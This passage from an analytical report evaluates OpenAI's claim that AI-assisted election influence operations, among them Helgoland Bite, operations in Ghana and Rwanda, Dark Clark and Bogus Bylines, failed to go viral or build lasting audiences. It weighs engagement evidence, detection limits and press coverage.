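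OpenAI placed Helgoland Bite toward the upper end of Category Two, citing little authentic engagement and little evidence that people widely shared its content. It published no counts of likes, replies or views to support this. In the Ghana case, OpenAI had explained why 900,000 followers probably meant very little, but here it did not say whether the 27,000 followers were real. Because 27,000 is more than a hundred times the following of A2Z's most popular X account, the rating needed more explanation than OpenAI gave.

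#### The Pravda network

A German-language site in the Pravda network regularly reposted the Telegram channel's content word for word. The network spreads pro-Kremlin material internationally, and the French government agency VIGINUM had identified the German site as part of an operation it calls Portal Kombat. One headline the site took from the channel called the AfD Germany's future.

The Pravda network's reposting of Helgoland Bite probably wasn't a breakthrough. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, examined the election with partners including Alliance4Europe and the German research group CeMAS. According to ISD's *Country Report* (2025), four Pravda domains were also copying articles from RT DE, the German service of the Russian state broadcaster, through news feeds and other automated methods. If the network collected Helgoland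 Bite's posts in the same way, the copying was automatic and is little evidence that readers wanted them.

Copies can still be useful to an operation. ISD describes a March 2025 study in which the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and the Finnish company CheckFirst found links to Pravda sites in Wikipedia references and in X's Community Notes, the explanations that users attach to posts. A reader could come across such a link without knowing of the Telegram channel. OpenAI did not report whether any of Helgoland Bite's material had spread this way.

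#### How Helgoland Bite compares with the larger operations

ISD's report focuses on bigger Russia-aligned operations. One of them, Storm-1516, planted false stories on imitation news sites and used influencers to spread them. Between November 5, 2024, and February 9, 2025, Storm-1516 and an allied Russian foundation published 12 false articles or videos in German, including invented abuse allegations against politicians. Ten influencers helped promote them, and the posts had at least 25 million views by the platforms' counts.

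Helgoland Bite's audience was tiny by comparison. But the posts with 25 million views drew only about 9,750 interactions, or roughly one for every 2,500 views, and ISD questioned whether the metrics were authentic. Some of the views may have been fake, like Empowering Ghana's followers.

Operation Overload, another pro-Russian campaign, tries to exhaust journalists and fact-checkers by sending them fakes to investigate. In January 2025, ISD found 48 of its X accounts posting 33 videos about the German election, often with AI-altered sound. More than 6,000 bots amplified them, and every post received all its reposts within one minute. The posts were in English, French, Spanish, Arabic and Japanese, but not German. ISD thought the operators wanted to discredit the election abroad, so these figures are weak evidence of what German voters saw.

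Copying a banned website, a much older method that requires no language model, had a clearer German audience. The EU had banned RT DE, but 20 copies of its site and 11 subdomains carried its content, and 17 of these 31 addresses still worked through Germany's three largest internet providers. The copies averaged about 45,300 visitors in December 2024, and 90% of the traffic came from Germany.

ISD and its partners also reviewed 100 public reports on interference in the 2017, 2021 and 2025 elections. They recorded 45 mentions of ChatGPT in connection with the 2025 vote, more than for any other AI tool. The number of mentions doesn't show how many operations used ChatGPT, and the product's fame alone would raise the count.

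Observers disagreed about how much the campaigns had affected the result. The AfD came second with almost 21%, a record for the party. Byline Times (2025) reported that AI-generated content and Russian disinformation had exposed voters to a significant amount of far-right material, and described calls for the government to acknowledge the effect on the AfD's result. CeMAS found that false claims about the integrity of the election had millions of views, which is good evidence that voters could see such material but doesn't establish that anyone changed their vote. Migration, a common subject of the campaigns, was also already prominent in the election debate. After officials accused Storm-1516 of faking videos of AfD ballots being shredded, an interior ministry spokesman said the campaign had not reached a wide audience.

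The AfD also made its own AI content. CeMAS found AI-generated elements in 6.5% of the images it examined from the party's posts on X, and the party rarely labeled them. Because the AfD posted these images under its own name, they fall outside OpenAI's definition of a covert influence operation.

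## How well does the claim that no operation went viral stand up, and how did outsiders receive it?

In October 2024, OpenAI wrote that it had not seen any operation that posted about elections "attracting viral engagement or building sustained audiences through their use of our models". The statement covered the year so far and the four networks that had posted about elections in the United States, Rwanda, India and the European Union. On November 8, three days after the American election, OpenAI repeated the claim, but only for operations about that election.

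Neither statement covers the Ghana or Germany operations, which OpenAI described in 2025 and placed individually in Category Two. The claim that none of the six operations went viral depends on those individual assessments for these two.

A Category Two rating doesn't establish the claim by itself. Under Nimmo's definition, an operation can reach several communities and remain a Two as long as it stays on one platform, so a post that a million people shared on X and nowhere else could qualify. Counts of likes, shares and followers are better evidence. OpenAI gave detailed counts for A2Z, Rwanda and Ghana, but it gave no counts of reactions to Helgoland Bite, whose X account had over 27,000 followers. If those followers were real, some people would call them a sustained audience. OpenAI set no threshold for "viral" or "sustained" in its two statements.

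The words "through their use of our models" narrow the claim further. OpenAI made an early version of the claim in the subtitle of its May 2024 announcement, which said it had seen "no significant audience increase due to our services". Suppose an operation has 50,000 followers when it starts writing its posts with ChatGPT and still has 50,000 a year later. Its audience is sustained, but this doesn't contradict the claim because the operation didn't gain that audience through the model. In the summary at the front of the October report, OpenAI drops this qualification and says only that the networks had not attracted viral engagement or built sustained audiences. That version is easier to test because it doesn't require working out what caused an audience to grow.

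### What OpenAI can see

According to the October report, operators mostly used OpenAI's models after acquiring email addresses and social media accounts but before publishing anything. OpenAI has to reconstruct what happened next from public posts, some of which are missing.

Two cases from the same report show gaps in what OpenAI could verify. Stop News, a Russian operation that ran imitation news sites about Britain and Africa, may have posted comments on Facebook and Instagram, but Meta removed its accounts and OpenAI could not check. The gambling network Bet Bot wrote text that looked like private messages, but OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had sent them. Neither operation was mainly about an election, but an election operation that works through private messages would be just as hard to measure.

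OpenAI also sees little of what operators do with other companies' models. In February 2025 it described itself as "one AI company among many", and A2Z's operator was later found using Anthropic's Claude. Some operators may use several models at once. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network*, describes invoices that the investigative group INPACT found in July 2026. The invoices showed that Politology, a Russian influence network, had been paying for both ChatGPT and Claude.

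OpenAI acknowledged these limits in October 2024, saying that AI companies' insights could strengthen but not replace the wider defenses against influence operations. The claim covers only OpenAI's own users, so it could be true even if an operation using another company's model reached millions of voters.

### Which operations come to light

In its October report, OpenAI said how it had detected each case. Of the eight cases that did not involve hacking groups, four began with public reporting by someone else and four with OpenAI's own investigations. Among the election networks, the Iranian and Rwandan cases began with outside leads, and OpenAI found A2Z itself.

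OpenAI needed a lead from Clemson University to find a Rwandan network that posted hundreds of tweets an hour, so it could easily have missed less active ones. It may also have missed a very active one in Ghana, where NewsGuard found 171 accounts that OpenAI's case study does not mention.

The evidence that no operation went viral is stronger than the evidence that none built a sustained audience. A post that reaches millions of people also reaches journalists, fact-checkers and rival campaigns, so a viral election operation would have trouble staying hidden. But an account that spent a year gaining 20,000 real followers in one region could escape detection. Operators more careful than the Rwandan ones, who left prompts in their posts, are harder to find and probably better at keeping an audience.

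OpenAI said only that it had not observed any operation go viral, and it called the October report a snapshot. Some operations also failed partly because OpenAI intervened, as when it stopped STOIC's comments about India within a day.

### The fake Russian troll

The most successful deception in the October report was a hoax about AI. On June 18, 2024, an X account posted what looked like an error message showing that its Russian-speaking operator had run out of credits for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The message included an instruction, in Russian, to argue in English for the Trump administration, and people took it as proof that they had caught a Russian troll.

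OpenAI found that its models could not have produced the message. It contained invalid code and the wrong model name, and somebody had apparently written it by hand. The same person had earlier used OpenAI's models to start arguments on X about fantasy games, motorcycles and whether the earth is flat. OpenAI thought the activity probably came from the United States, and banned the account.

OpenAI placed the hoax at the upper end of Category Three, above every real influence operation in the report. Mainstream journalists had asked about the post, and OpenAI said the rating would have risen to Category Four if media coverage had amplified it.

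It seems fair for OpenAI to leave the hoax out of its claim. The hoax concerned a presidential candidate in an election year, it went viral, and the person responsible had used OpenAI's models, but a model did not write the post that spread, and OpenAI did not count the account among its election networks.

The hoax raises a bigger problem for OpenAI's way of measuring impact. A screenshot of the original post showed five reposts, 14 quotes and three likes, slightly more than A2Z's posts got. Other people's posts about it spread at least a thousand times as far, and users carried it to LinkedIn and Reddit. An investigator who counted only the reactions to the original would have called it a failure. OpenAI knew it had spread because the copies were widespread and identified their source. If people had retold an operation's false story about a candidate in their own words, the original post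 would have had the same low numbers, and the copies would have been much harder to trace.

OpenAI looked for some kinds of secondary spread, such as shares of the Iranian operation's articles and news coverage of the Ghanaian one. But likes and shares could not show how much the Rwandan network had helped its hashtags to trend, as OpenAI said, or whether anyone read the Pravda network's copies of Helgoland Bite's posts. They also don't measure persuasion, because a voter can read and believe a comment without responding to it.

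### Why the audiences stayed small

Nimmo's explanation is that AI helps these operators write more and translate better, but they still have to get the material in front of people in a way that seems credible. "If you don't have the distribution systems", Nimmo told reporters in remarks published by KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, "you're going to struggle getting it across".

The later history of Stop News fits this explanation. In a follow-up, OpenAI (2025) reported that the operation used an AI-generated newsreader in 56 videos on TikTok and 50 on YouTube. The YouTube videos averaged about 5,100 views, and the most popular TikTok video had 63,300. But OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had reshared the videos or that the media had cited them, and the operation's main X account for Africa had 172 followers.

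OpenAI had originally placed Stop News in Category Three largely because its websites had formed "information partnerships" with real organizations, including a Yorkshire church, a Welsh school and a Californian association of chambers of commerce. All three announced the arrangement to their own audiences. The operation got its higher rating mainly by reaching those audiences, and much less through its AI-written articles.

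If Nimmo is right, the small audiences of 2024 depended on who was using the models. An operator who already had access to newspapers, influencers or a popular channel would not have the same difficulty reaching people. Nimmo also warned against complacency, because operations that have failed for years can suddenly break out if nobody is looking for them.

### How the press and politicians reacted

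Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) described most of the operations in OpenAI's May report as "feckless efforts with little impact". In October, CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, likewise judged that AI had not made a dramatic difference for the people misusing it.

Other coverage of the October report was more alarming. The Independent's headline, *ChatGPT is being used to disrupt elections around the world, OpenAI warns*, is hard to reconcile with networks whose posts mostly got no likes. Tech Monitor also led with the misuse, but then reported that it had failed to attract an audience. Straight Arrow News wrongly reported that OpenAI had disrupted more than 20 attempts to influence elections. That total included hackers debugging malware, and only four of the networks had posted about elections.

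The way OpenAI wrote the report probably contributed to this mistake. The summary mentions "this year of global elections" and gives the total of more than 20 operations in the next paragraph, but the count of four election networks doesn't appear until three pages later.

GZERO Media, which covers international politics, took the May report as a sign that OpenAI wanted to be seen as a responsible actor. Reporting that it banned many bad actors and that none of them achieved much is good publicity for OpenAI, which is a reason to look for other evidence. Meta counted only about 2,500 followers for STOIC's Pages and Instagram accounts, although Meta also benefits from reporting a small number. NewsGuard, which has no obvious interest in playing down misinformation, found that most of the engagement with the 171 Ghanaian accounts it identified came from within the network.

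The BJP's complaint that OpenAI disclosed STOIC's Indian comments too late applies even more strongly to other countries. OpenAI first described A2Z and the Rwandan network in October 2024, months after the relevant elections, and it also published the Ghanaian and German cases after those countries had voted. It gave voters plenty of notice only in the Iranian case, which it disclosed nearly twelve weeks before the American election.

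One argument for waiting is that an announcement during a campaign can bring an obscure operation far more attention than it attracted on its own, and can make people suspect that ordinary disagreement comes from foreign trolls. This argument is weaker for operations that are still active on social media after losing access to ChatGPT, as Empowering Ghana was. Voters who saw its posts in the last days of the campaign could have used the information.

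### Higher ratings in 2026

Many operations still reach almost nobody. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a Chinese-origin campaign against American data centers that did not spread meaningfully beyond its own activity. PC Gamer reports that OpenAI placed it in Category One. Three later operations spread further.

The first was the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published on August 25, describes how ChatGPT users in Russia promoted the institute on five platforms. The institute's website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts and ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favored Russia. OpenAI checked 36 of its articles and found that 34 had been published elsewhere and copied. One, on migration policy, carried the name and photograph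 of an Australian professor of food chemistry.

The institute's posts typically got few views, but the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the operation at the lower end of Category Three. One of the channels criticized the German government in German, but OpenAI did not name any election as a target.

In *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Jessica Brandt of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, agreed that the operation's reach was modest but thought the institute it had built was more significant. Brandt formerly directed the US intelligence center on foreign influence. The institute had listed at least three of the council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of it. She also urged AI companies to publish threat reports as routinely as social media companies do. The institute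 disputed press coverage of OpenAI's findings in an unsigned statement.

On October 8, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian operation called Dark Clark and an Iranian one called Bogus Bylines. OpenAI rated Dark Clark Category Five, the first operation it had disrupted at that level, according to both Lautman and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

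Dark Clark worked across Latin America. Its operators used a fake persona, "Mia Clark", to hire and pay researchers for a body called the Social Research Center. The researchers apparently did not know they were working for Russians. OpenAI called it the most complex front identity it had disrupted (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted*, 2026).

The operators claimed that in May 2026 they posed as education officials in Lima and emailed Peruvian schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured the nationalist Stepan Bandera. Stories about this appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, and some quoted a Polish member of the European Parliament. A reaction from a politician is the kind of amplification that Category Five describes. OpenAI cautioned that the operators had exaggerated their successes to their superiors and claimed credit for events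 they had nothing to do with.

The operation does not contradict OpenAI's claim about elections. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that some of the activity seemed intended to influence domestic politics in Argentina and Bolivia, but none of Antoniuk, Lautman or Bot Mutiny names an election among its targets. The operators also used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with it. Even a Category Five operation can therefore fall outside a claim about audiences gained "through" the models.

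The exceptions are more troubling. According to Antoniuk, the operators used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings, and some of this material appeared online. Some of the operation's false claims reached enough people for fact-checkers to examine them and officials to deny them. If operators did the same to a candidate during a campaign, OpenAI would find it hard to repeat its 2024 claim.

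Bogus Bylines allows a more direct test of Nimmo's argument, because the same operators used ChatGPT on content they distributed in two ways. They wrote batches of social media comments, which drew little engagement and which OpenAI rated Category Two. They also polished long articles and pitched them to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. About a dozen outlets published or republished almost 100 of these articles, and OpenAI rated that effort Category Four.

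The comparison is not quite fair, since an operation gets a Four on the scale for media amplification however many people read the result. One of the outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but the follower count doesn't show how many opened the articles. Still, Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI saw the same pattern across the 30 influence operations it had exposed. Those that got material into real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. All six election operations relied mainly on their own accounts, channels and websites.
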